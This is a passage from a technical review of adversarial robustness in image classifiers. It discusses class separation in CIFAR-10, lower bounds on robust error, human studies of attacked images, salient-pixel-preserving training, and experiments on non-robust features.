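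For every image in four datasets, they searched for the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance they found in each dataset, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of digits, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Separation needed (2ε) | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
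|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by 0.212, or 54 steps out of 255, in at least one pixel value. Perturbing both images by the usual maximum could close a gap of only 16 steps. Yang and colleagues left a few exceptions out of the table: three SVHN images, including a picture that appears twice with different labels, and a few images from Restricted ImageNet, where three duplicated pictures have both a cat and a dog label. They did not measure CIFAR-100, where the loss of clean accuracy is largest, or the full ImageNet.

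They then proved that every r-separated distribution has a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The classifier measures the distance from an image x to the nearest member of each class, and picks the class with the smallest:

$$f_i(x) = \tfrac{1}{r}\,\text{dist}(x, X_i), \qquad \text{answer} = \text{the } i \text{ with the smallest } f_i(x)$$

Here Xᵢ is the set of all images of class i that can occur. An unaltered cat image is at distance 0 from the set of cat images and at least 2r from every other class. By the triangle inequality, moving the image by ε changes each distance by at most ε. After the attack, the image is at most ε from the set of cat images and at least 2r − ε from every other class, so the answer is still "cat" whenever ε is smaller than r.

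If the distance measured on CIFAR-10 held for all images, r would be 27/255. An attacker with a budget of 8 steps could then move a cat image at most 8 steps from the cats, which would leave it at least 46 steps from the other classes.

Yang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification. They pointed out that the best-known theoretical example of a conflict between robustness and accuracy, by Tsipras and colleagues, uses a distribution without this separation. *Robust Alignment* (2026) cites the measurement as direct evidence that classifiers that are both robust and accurate exist and that existing methods are at fault.

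### The lowest robust error any classifier could have

Bhagoji and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without assuming that all images of different classes are far apart. They considered pairs of images, one from each of two classes, that an attacker can make identical. Under attack, a classifier can get at most one image in each pair right, so the number of such pairs limits its accuracy.

Suppose there are 100 images of each class, and the attacker can match up at most 10 cats with 10 different dogs in this way. Every classifier then makes at least 10 errors on the 200 images, a robust error of 5%. The paper states this in the language of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Moving a cat onto a dog costs 0 if the attacker can make them identical and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest average cost of moving one class onto the other,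 then

$$\text{lowest possible robust error} = \frac{1-C}{2}$$

In the example, 90 of the 100 cats have no partner, so C is 0.9 and the formula again gives 5%. This is a lower bound for any practical classifier, and some function achieves it. Dohmatob (2020) also derived such formulas from optimal transport in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, with a matching algorithm to compute the best attack.

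Bhagoji and colleagues found that the bound for two of the CIFAR-10 classes is zero at ℓ∞ budgets up to about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the method to more than two classes, where groups of three or more images can also conflict. If an attacker can make any two of three images identical, but not all three at once, a classifier that guesses between the two possibilities can be right half the time. If the attacker can make all three identical, the classifier can be right only a third of the time. These larger groups mattered little at small budgets. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the bound was still zero at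 an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, four times the one RobustBench uses.

Trained networks do much worse than this. Dai and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES on 3,000 images of planes, birds and ships. At a perturbation budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero, the network's error under attack was about 60% on its own training images, compared with 67% for giving every image the same answer. So at large budgets, adversarial training can fail to fit even its training data, although the images still allow near-zero error under attack.

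### Randomly labelled images are separated too

The measured distances and the error bounds both describe a finite collection of images. Separation of the distribution is a much stronger claim, since it covers every image that could occur. Adding images can lower the smallest distance but never raise it, so the 0.212 measured for CIFAR-10 is an upper limit on the smallest distance in the full distribution.

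Yang and colleagues acknowledged this, but replied that images close to another class must be rare because none turned up in the test set. That is reasonable if "close" means close to one of the 50,000 training images. If none of 10,000 test images is closer than 0.22 to a training image of another class, the share of new images that are is probably below 0.03%. But a new image of a cat could be far from all the training images and still be close to a possible image of a dog that nobody has photographed.

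Yang and colleagues report a result in their appendix that looks like a more serious problem. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance fell to 0.125 between training images and to 0.098 between test and training images. They correctly took the drop as evidence that the real classes are better separated than random ones. However, even the randomly labeled images are well over the 0.062 apart that the usual budget requires.

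The proof therefore implies that a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists for these images even with random labels, and the transport bound at 8/255 is zero. Yet nothing in the training images could help anyone predict the random label of a new one. These results show only that the given images are far enough apart for someone who already knows their labels to construct such a classifier, not that a learner could find one.

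The distances between images are large partly because of the norm used to measure them. Siedel and colleagues note that high ℓ∞ distances are expected between images with so many pixel values. Two nearly identical pictures count as far apart if a single pixel is much brighter in one of them.

The averages suggest that ℓ∞ distance has very little to do with what an image shows. The nearest training image with a different label is 0.479 away on average with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones. If pictures of cats were much closer to each other than to other pictures, shuffling the labels would have lowered that average considerably, because many of a cat's nearest neighbors would have gotten other labels. A classifier that used ℓ∞ distances to the training images would probably do badly on new images. The classifier in the proof avoids this only because it has access to every possible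 image of every class.

### From existence to learning

Yang and colleagues also checked whether a neural network can represent a robust and accurate function for these images. They trained a WideResNet-40-10 on CIFAR-10 with the test images included, which they acknowledged was an unfair advantage, and it reached 100% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy. With the same architecture and training loss but without the test images, the figures were 83.87% and 41.75%. An ordinary network can therefore classify 60,000 images correctly, even under perturbations of the allowed size. But because the network memorized the answers, the result doesn't show that a network can represent such a function for all images, and it isn't evidence that training can find one.

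Robustness does not necessarily make a network classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked people to classify them. Four robust classifiers predicted people's answers better than chance, but less well than the majority answer of other participants did. The same was true of 17 other models from RobustBench. These results show that many functions can be considerably robust and still classify images differently from people. They provide little evidence of how often the models differ from people on ordinary photographs, because an algorithm designed the images to provoke disagreement.

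A network that learned human judgement perfectly would be only as accurate as people are. Suppose people agree with a dataset's labels on 94% of the test images and a standard network agrees on 96%. The five premises then guarantee a robust classifier with 94% clean accuracy, so a loss of two points would be consistent with them. Suggala and colleagues assumed that people are Bayes classifiers because people supply the labels, but a person looking at a small, blurred picture may disagree with whoever labelled it.

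The tradeoff comes back if the reference classifier in the theorem is not a Bayes classifier. Minimizing ordinary error then favors the most accurate classifier, while minimizing adversarial risk favors the reference. A small λ gives a classifier close to the most accurate one, and a large λ gives one that copies the reference, including its mistakes.

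## Are the perturbations really harmless to people?

If some perturbations within the budget change what people see in a picture, adversarial training teaches the network wrong labels, and a loss of accuracy is less surprising. The usual budgets rest on the assumption that perturbations this small don't change what people see. Several groups have since shown perturbed pictures to people, and one has shown them to a monkey.

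People can often notice a perturbation, but it is harmless unless it changes what they call the picture. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether pictures of birds contained a perturbation. The participants almost always missed changes of 1/255, but they spotted most changes of 4/255 and more than 80% of those at 8/255, the standard CIFAR budget. So perturbations of that size are often visible, at least in pictures of 224 × 224 pixels and to people who have just seen examples of what to look for. But someone who spots faint speckles on a sparrow will presumably still call it a sparrow.

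### Three people, GPT-4 and 2,629 attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their best network leads the main CIFAR-10 track of RobustBench, but under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, it misclassifies 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labeled the attacked versions of all 2,629, working at their own pace over several days. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They then labeled the unaltered versions. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the attacked versions.

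On average, the three people labeled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4. Each person did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, and the average drop was 25%. In one case, the attack made a horse look like a dog.

Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if people can no longer recognize its original class. Raters were often right even when unsure, so one correct answer could be a lucky guess. The team therefore counted an image as valid only if at least two of the four raters got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack seems to have produced a recognizable picture of something else. Others showed no clear object.

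To estimate human accuracy on the whole attacked test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack. Adding the average rater's correct answers on the other 2,629 gives 90.46%, close to the ceiling they predict for networks from their scaling analysis.

| Attacked test images | Network's robust accuracy | Estimated human accuracy |
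|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| The 9,273 left after removing invalid images | 79.49% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid images raises the human estimate partly by construction, because the rule discards images that people got wrong.

There were only three raters, and all of them knew CIFAR-10 and worked on the project. The assumption about the other 7,371 images is also generous, since people probably mislabel some of them. Bartoldson and colleagues describe the resulting human accuracy as an upper bound.

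However, the perturbations didn't cause all of the raters' mistakes. The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it gets 632 of the 2,629 images wrong before any attack, and some of those are probably hard for people too. The raters labeled about 89% of the unaltered versions correctly if the average drop of 25% means percentage points, or about 85% if it is a relative drop. That means they got 300 to 400 images wrong without any perturbation. They got about 950 of the attacked versions wrong, so the attack accounts for roughly 560 to 660 mistakes, or about 6% of the test set.

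The premise that these perturbations never affect people would be false even if the number were much smaller, because some perturbations of 8/255 do change the label people give to a CIFAR-10 image. It is still uncertain how often this happens, and whether it happens with larger images and smaller perturbation budgets.

### Brief glances and forced choices

Earlier experiments needed special conditions to find any effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns that interfere with further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations had an ℓ∞ size of 32/255, four times the CIFAR budget. They came from an attack on ten networks at once, each with an extra layer that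 blurred the picture roughly as the eye does.

A large perturbation might cause mistakes just by making a picture harder to see. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same picture, which kept its size and texture but removed nearly all its effect on networks. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on the flipped controls.

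Elsayed and colleagues also tested whether a perturbation could steer people toward a particular wrong answer. For example, they perturbed a picture of an airplane toward "dog" and asked people whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the targeted class more often than chance. But with unlimited time, they could generally still name the true object, so these results do not contradict the premise.

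Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used perturbations from 2/255 to 16/255. Participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side and chose which looked more like a given class. In one experiment with 389 people, the attack had pushed one version toward, for example, "cat" and the other toward "truck". Participants might be asked which of two pictures of an omelet looked more like a cat.

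Even with perturbations of 2/255, people chose the version that the attack had pushed toward the class in question 52% of the time, a small but statistically reliable difference from the 50% expected from guessing. A network not used to make the perturbations chose that version 85.3% of the time. When people had to name single pictures, they made relatively few mistakes, even at 16/255.

Forced-choice experiments can exaggerate how much people and networks have in common. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports that their agreement on adversarial images is weak and highly variable, and attributes much of that agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as color. With better controls, agreement fell close to chance. Such guessing is less likely to explain the cat-and-truck experiment, because people's choice between the same two pictures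 depended on which class the question named.

A shift as small as the one at 2/255 may violate the consistency condition of Raghunathan and colleagues, but "omelet" is still the best label for an omelet that looks very slightly more like a cat.

### Perturbations made against robust networks

The effects are much larger when the attack targets a robust network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, attacked several versions of ResNet-50, one with standard training and others with adversarial training. They recruited 119 people online, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine animal classes.

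Perturbations made against the standard network had almost no effect on people, even at an ℓ2 budget of 30. At the same budget, perturbations made against a network adversarially trained with a budget of 3 changed people's answers about 90% of the time. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Follow-up experiments with viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds gave similar results, so short exposure doesn't seem to explain the effect.

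A standard network changes its answer in response to patterns that people barely notice, so an attacker only needs to alter those patterns. A robust network doesn't respond to many of them, so the attacker has to alter edges, textures and colors that people also use. Bartoldson and colleagues saw such changes in the images that fooled their network.

A budget of 30 is very large, though. Each picture contains 150,528 numbers, so an attacker could change every one of them by almost 20 steps out of 255. The standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 length of at most 6.1 here. At 30, the attacker may not need a network to fool people. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites a result by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) that at ℓ2 budgets above 20, one can fool people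 by pasting in an object from another class.

The smaller budgets in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues are more informative. People first chose the class a perturbation was aimed at more than 10% of the time at a budget of about 9, equivalent to changing every number in the image by 6 steps. This is more than the 4 steps of the standard ImageNet budget and less than the 8 allowed on CIFAR. The comparison is rough because the two norms permit different perturbations and CIFAR pictures are tiny. But it fits with the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found on CIFAR at 8/255, and it suggests such images are less common on ImageNet at 4/255.

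### Nobody can compute the gradient of a person

Attacks on a neural network use its gradients, which nobody can compute for a brain. Researchers instead optimize a picture against a network, then check whether it affects people in the same way. If it doesn't, people may be robust, or the network may be a poor substitute for human vision.

At a budget of 30, perturbations made against a robust network changed nearly all of people's answers. Random perturbations of the same length don't disturb human recognition, and perturbations made against a standard network hardly do. Failed attacks can therefore be misleading, since testing only those two kinds would have suggested that people were robust at this budget.

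Guo and colleagues came closer to attacking a brain directly. They recorded activity at 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. They built a network to predict these sites' responses, attacked the network, and showed the perturbed pictures to the monkey. After each day's recordings, they retrained the network on the new responses and attacked it again. For perturbations of ℓ2 size 1, the effect on the monkey's neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days. The early attacks therefore greatly understated the neurons' sensitivity, and the later ones may have done so too.

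A perturbation of this size is smaller than changing a single pixel from black to white. When Guo and colleagues asked 50 people to compare perturbed pictures with the originals, the participants detected the difference 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The neural sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. Perturbations with an average ℓ2 size of 4 could make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred class as strongly as it normally responded to its most preferred class.

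However, disturbing individual neurons may not change how a person identifies a picture. Guo and colleagues suggest that human recognition may be less robust than it appears, or that the brain may correct the disturbance by combining signals from many neurons or at a later stage of processing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The human accuracy of 90.46% on attacked CIFAR-10 images has the same limitation. AutoAttack optimized those images against a network, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that the figure does not measure how well people would do under an attack aimed at them. Comparing it with the network's 73.71% therefore favors people. An attack designed for human vision could only lower the 90.46%, but nobody knows by how much.

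This uncertainty matters for the claim that people are both robust and accurate. It matters less for explaining why adversarially trained networks lose accuracy, because adversarial training uses perturbations made to fool the network being trained, not the worst perturbations for people. Researchers can show people images with these perturbations and ask what they see.

### When the budget includes a change of meaning

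When a perturbation within the budget makes an image of a horse look like a dog to people, adversarial training and the benchmark both keep the label "horse", so they penalize a network for answering "dog" as a person would.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) describes two kinds of error. A classifier can be too sensitive, changing its answer when the meaning of a picture stays the same, or too invariant, keeping its answer when the meaning changes. A fixed budget limits only the size of a change, so it may include some that alter the meaning. If it does, a network that becomes robust throughout the budget also becomes insensitive to those changes.

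Suggala and colleagues define adversarial risk to exclude perturbations that change the true label, and they show examples of such perturbations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. These examples are weak evidence about the usual benchmarks because their ℓ2 budget was 6, while the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR image. The deceptive images of Bartoldson and colleagues are better evidence because they stay within the standard budget.

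For CIFAR-10, the distances that Yang and colleagues measured seem to rule out the obvious way adversarial training could lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. If a real photograph of a dog lay within the perturbation budget of a training photograph of a horse, training would force the wrong answer on the dog.

The damage would have to be more indirect. A network uses the same weights for every picture, so if training repeatedly pairs faint traces of a dog's muzzle with the label "horse", the network may rely less on muzzles in general and then misclassify real dogs whose muzzles are hard to see. This is plausible, but the human studies don't measure it.

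Bartoldson and colleagues show that a training attack can produce such a picture. They ran their ten-step training attack on the test image of a horse that AutoAttack had made look like a dog. The result looked like a horse, a dog, or something in between. They don't report how often this happens.

### Training that leaves meaningful pixels alone

One possible remedy is to stop the training attack from touching the parts of a picture that carry its meaning. Redgrave and Czajka call their version Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training, or SIP-AT. It begins with a map M(x) that has a 1 for every number in the image that should stay as it is and a 0 for every other number. The trainer computes an ordinary adversarial perturbation δ and then erases it wherever the map has a 1:

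$$\delta' = \delta \cdot (1 - M(x))$$

The network learns from x + δ′ with the original label. At test time, the attacker may change every pixel as usual.

For a dataset of 200 bird species, Redgrave and Czajka used hand-drawn outlines of the birds. They also computed maps automatically for all their datasets. To do this, they took an adversarially trained network, calculated how strongly its output responded to each pixel value in the image, and protected the smallest set of values that accounted for half of the total response.

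The table compares SIP-AT with ordinary adversarial training. Both used a budget of 8/255, and the robust accuracies measure performance against AutoAttack at the same budget.

| Dataset and network | Clean, standard training | Clean, adversarial training | Clean, SIP-AT | Robust, adversarial training | Robust, SIP-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91.67% | 74.39% | 82.34% | 28.40% | 35.10% |
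| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 93.55% | 83.85% | 86.07% | 45.52% | 36.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 70.90% | 53.98% | 58.97% | 14.76% | 11.79% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | 74.65% | 57.39% | 63.93% | 17.23% | 13.00% |
| Birds, ResNet-50, human outlines | 73.72% | 34.63% | 52.28% | 4.59% | 5.04% |
| Birds, ResNet-50, computed maps | 73.72% | 34.63% | 57.21% | 4.59% | 1.64% |
| Birds, DenseNet-121, human outlines | 76.88% | 37.44% | 58.29% | 5.68% | 6.70% |
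| Birds, DenseNet-121, computed maps | 76.88% | 37.44% | 63.32% | 5.68% | 1.69% |

SIP-AT raised clean accuracy in all eight comparisons but lowered robust accuracy in five of them, by 9 points for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, so the paper's title overstates the result. Clean accuracy rose most on the bird images, where ordinary adversarial training lowers it by 39 points. Bird species often differ only in small markings, which a small perturbation may be enough to hide.

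One CIFAR-10 baseline is suspiciously weak. The ResNet-18 reached 74.39% clean accuracy with ordinary adversarial training, but Hou and Liu got 84.07% with the same architecture, method and budget, which is higher than SIP-AT's 82.34%. Some of SIP-AT's improvement may therefore come from a training recipe that suited ordinary adversarial training badly.

A larger problem is that protecting pixels also weakens the training attack, and training on weaker attacks lowers clean accuracy less, even when the choice of protected pixels is meaningless. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen pixels would separate the two effects, but none of the six training methods that Redgrave and Czajka compared does this. They did include friendly adversarial training, which uses the least damaging perturbations that still fool the network and no information about where the object is. On the bird images,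 it had higher clean and robust accuracy than SIP-AT with human outlines, for both networks.

Computed maps led to higher clean accuracy than human outlines, by about 5 points for both networks, although they often included areas outside the bird. This does not fit well with the idea of protecting meaning. Redgrave and Czajka give the example of a hummingbird feeder, which can help predict the label "hummingbird" without being part of the bird. This suggests that at least some of the improvement comes from preserving whatever predicts the label, whether or not a person would look at it.

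### How much of the loss could invalid images explain?

Invalid images directly limit robust accuracy, because their benchmark labels are not the answers people would give. The effect of these images on clean accuracy is less certain. Clean accuracy also falls when the perturbation budget is small, which suggests that they are not the whole explanation.

In Hou and Liu's measurements, training at 2/255 produced between 23% and 47% of the clean-accuracy loss found at 8/255, depending on the dataset and network. At 2/255, people's choices between two versions of a picture are barely different from chance, and it seems unlikely that many training images change class. The experiment with people used pictures larger than CIFAR images and a different attack, so it doesn't measure this directly. Changes of class are even harder to accept as the explanation for the 5.6 points that the ResNet-18 lost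 on CIFAR-100 at 1/255.

Invalid images could therefore explain at most roughly half to three quarters of the loss at 8/255. The true share is probably much smaller, since whatever lowers accuracy at 2/255 presumably lowers it more at 8/255. The loss that Tsipras and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 also grew roughly in proportion to the budget. If invalid images were the main cause, we would expect the loss to stay small until perturbations began to change what people see, and then to rise sharply.

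Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network at 8/255 with the original labels. Because it is so robust, attacks on it should be especially likely to produce pictures that mislead people. Yet its clean accuracy is almost ten points higher than that of Hou and Liu's ResNet-18, which was also trained at 8/255, so invalid images can't easily explain the difference between the two networks. A large network with a huge training set may be less affected by wrong labels, but then network size and the amount of data would be part of the explanation.

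On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, invalid training images might lower clean accuracy by a point or two, though this is a guess. On ImageNet at 4/255, the drop is probably smaller. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from training as well as from the benchmark. Doing so with the same budget and network would measure the effect.

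## Do networks gain accuracy from patterns people do not use?

Invalid images probably explain only a small part of the loss. Another explanation is that a standard network gets some of its accuracy from patterns that people don't use. If a faint texture appears slightly more often in pictures of cats than of trucks, standard training will teach the network to use it, whether or not people can see it. An attacker can reverse such a texture within the perturbation budget. Adversarial training therefore teaches the network to ignore it, and the network loses whatever accuracy the texture provided.

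A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary images but that a perturbation within the budget can reverse. If people never relied on such features, they would give the same answers under attack, but we could infer little from their robustness about how accurate a robust network can be.

### One reliable feature and 10,000 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues invented a distribution in which a loss is unavoidable. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other d features are only weakly related to the label. Each is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1:

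$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first feature matches the label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature matches it only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

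Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. This can't flip the sign of x₁, which is either 1 or −1. But subtracting 0.06 from each weak feature of a positive example moves its mean from 0.03 to −0.03, the mean for a negative example. The average of the weak features then has the right sign only about 0.1% of the time.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.06 |
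|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Bayes classifier (uses both) | 99.95% | Under 1% |

With a smaller budget of 0.01, the average would still be right 97.7% of the time under attack, so a robust classifier could keep using it. At 0.03, the weak features would be useless under attack. A larger budget makes more patterns unusable, which fits the gradual loss of accuracy researchers measure on photographs.

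Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training makes a simple linear classifier ignore the weak features. The proof requires these features to be slightly stronger, with a mean of at least 0.04 when there are 10,000 of them. Under the worst perturbation, each weak feature points away from the correct label on average, so any weight on it increases the loss. The adversarially trained classifier uses only x₁, and its clean accuracy is 95%, compared with more than 99% after standard training. More data wouldn't help, because the proof assumes full knowledge of the distribution.

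### Why no classifier can avoid the tradeoff

Their main theorem covers every possible classifier. If a classifier's clean error is at most δ, its robust accuracy against a budget of at least 2η is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The proof uses a single attack, which shifts every weak feature by 2η so that the weak features look like those of the other class. On unaltered examples, x₁ and the weak features indicate the same class 95% of the time. In the other 5%, they conflict because x₁ is wrong. Under attack, they conflict 95% of the time, and x₁ is right in those cases. Nothing in the input distinguishes the two kinds of conflict, so the classifier has to treat them alike.

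Let u be the share of conflicts in which the classifier follows x₁. Let v be the share of the remaining cases in which it gives the answer that neither x₁ nor the weak features support. Then

$$\text{clean error} = 0.05u + 0.95v$$
$$\text{accuracy under this attack} = 0.95u + 0.05v$$

Nineteen times the clean error is 0.95u + 18.05v, which is at least as large as the accuracy under attack. A classifier that follows x₁ in every conflict reaches this limit exactly, with a clean error of 5% and an accuracy under attack of 95%.

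Tsipras and colleagues found similar behavior in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training put weight even on pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation. When they trained classifiers in the standard way on only the most strongly correlated pixels and then added weaker ones, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell, as the theory predicts. However, their table of results for this task must contain a mistake. It gives the adversarially trained classifier 70.05% accuracy on clean test digits and 74.65% on attacked ones, but an attack can't raise accuracy if the attacker is allowed to leave a digit unchanged.

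### Are photographs like the invented distribution?

Yang and colleagues objected that the classes in this example overlap, whereas the image classes they measured are well separated. The example's classes overlap because the first feature is sometimes wrong and the others follow normal distributions, which have no upper or lower limit, so any combination of features can occur in either class.

They are right that the classes overlap, but measuring distances between examples would not have detected the overlap. Suppose we draw 60,000 examples from the distribution above, which is the number of images in CIFAR-10. Any two examples differ in 10,000 independent random numbers, and some of those differences will almost certainly be large. Even the closest two examples from different classes would be more than 4 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, and perturbing both by the full budget would reduce that distance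 by at most 0.12. The sample would look well separated, although no classifier for the distribution can have both 99% clean accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy. The distances between photographs therefore can't rule out a similar tradeoff.

Ignoring non-robust features doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-dimensional example in which standard training finds an accurate but non-robust boundary and adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ignoring the non-robust feature doesn't reduce accuracy there because the robust feature already classifies every example correctly. Clean accuracy falls only if some examples can't be classified correctly without the non-robust feature.

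### Datasets built from a network's features

Ilyas and colleagues looked for non-robust features in real photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labeled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive under the worst perturbation:

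$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

In the example with 10,000 weak features, x₁ has a correlation of 0.90 with the correct label, and the attack reduces it to 0.84. The rescaled average of the weak features has a correlation of 0.95, which the attack changes to −0.95. The average is therefore more useful than x₁ on ordinary data, but under attack it tends to indicate the wrong label.

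Nobody can list all the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used the features of trained networks instead. A network's last layer computes the class from a list of numbers produced by the layer before it, and they treated these numbers as the network's features.

Their first experiment used a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training image, they picked another at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until the robust network produced nearly the same numbers for both. They then gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Because the starting image was random, anything left over from it was unrelated to the label. They built a second dataset the same way, using a standard network.

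New networks then learned from these datasets, and Ilyas and colleagues tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images:

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Built with the robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
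| Built with the standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training produced some robustness when the images contained mainly the robust network's features, which suggests that part of the fragility comes from the data. But the effect is much weaker than that of adversarial training, and it shrinks under stronger tests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with AutoAttack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* and measured a robust accuracy of about 19% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and about 12% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

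### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify new images. Ilyas and colleagues took a picture of, for example, a cat and added a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5 that made a standard network classify it as a deer. They then labeled the altered picture "deer". They did this for the whole training set, so nearly every label would look wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures in the standard way and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

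In one version, the new class was chosen at random for each picture. In the other, it was always the next class in the dataset's list, so every cat was labeled "deer".

| Training images | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed and relabeled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed and relabeled as the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

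The next-class version is the more striking of the two, because a network that learned from the visible content of its training pictures would mislabel the test images, calling a cat a "deer", for example. The network gave such next-class answers on only 16.2% of the test images and the correct answer on 43.7%. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10.

Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations made against a robust network. Such perturbations rarely change the robust network's answer, so they should add few useful patterns of the new class. The newly trained network gave the correct answer on 5.8% of the test images and the next-class answer on 65.5%.

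Non-robust features can thus classify many new photographs, which accidental patterns in the training set couldn't do. But the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy a network loses when it stops using non-robust features. A robust network may classify most of the same photographs correctly using other features. The adversarially trained network in the first experiment had a clean accuracy of 90.83%, only 4.4 points below the standard network's, although non-robust features alone had given 63.3% accuracy.

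The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, trained against the usual perturbations of up to 8/255, has a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Since no network can exceed 100%, a network that robust need not lose more than 6.3 points by giving up fragile patterns. The network of Mądry and colleagues, trained against perturbations of the same size, falls 12.9 points short of 100%, so the loss of fragile patterns can't account for all its errors.

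### Objections to the relabeling experiment

The journal *Distill* published several responses to these experiments, along with an introduction by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

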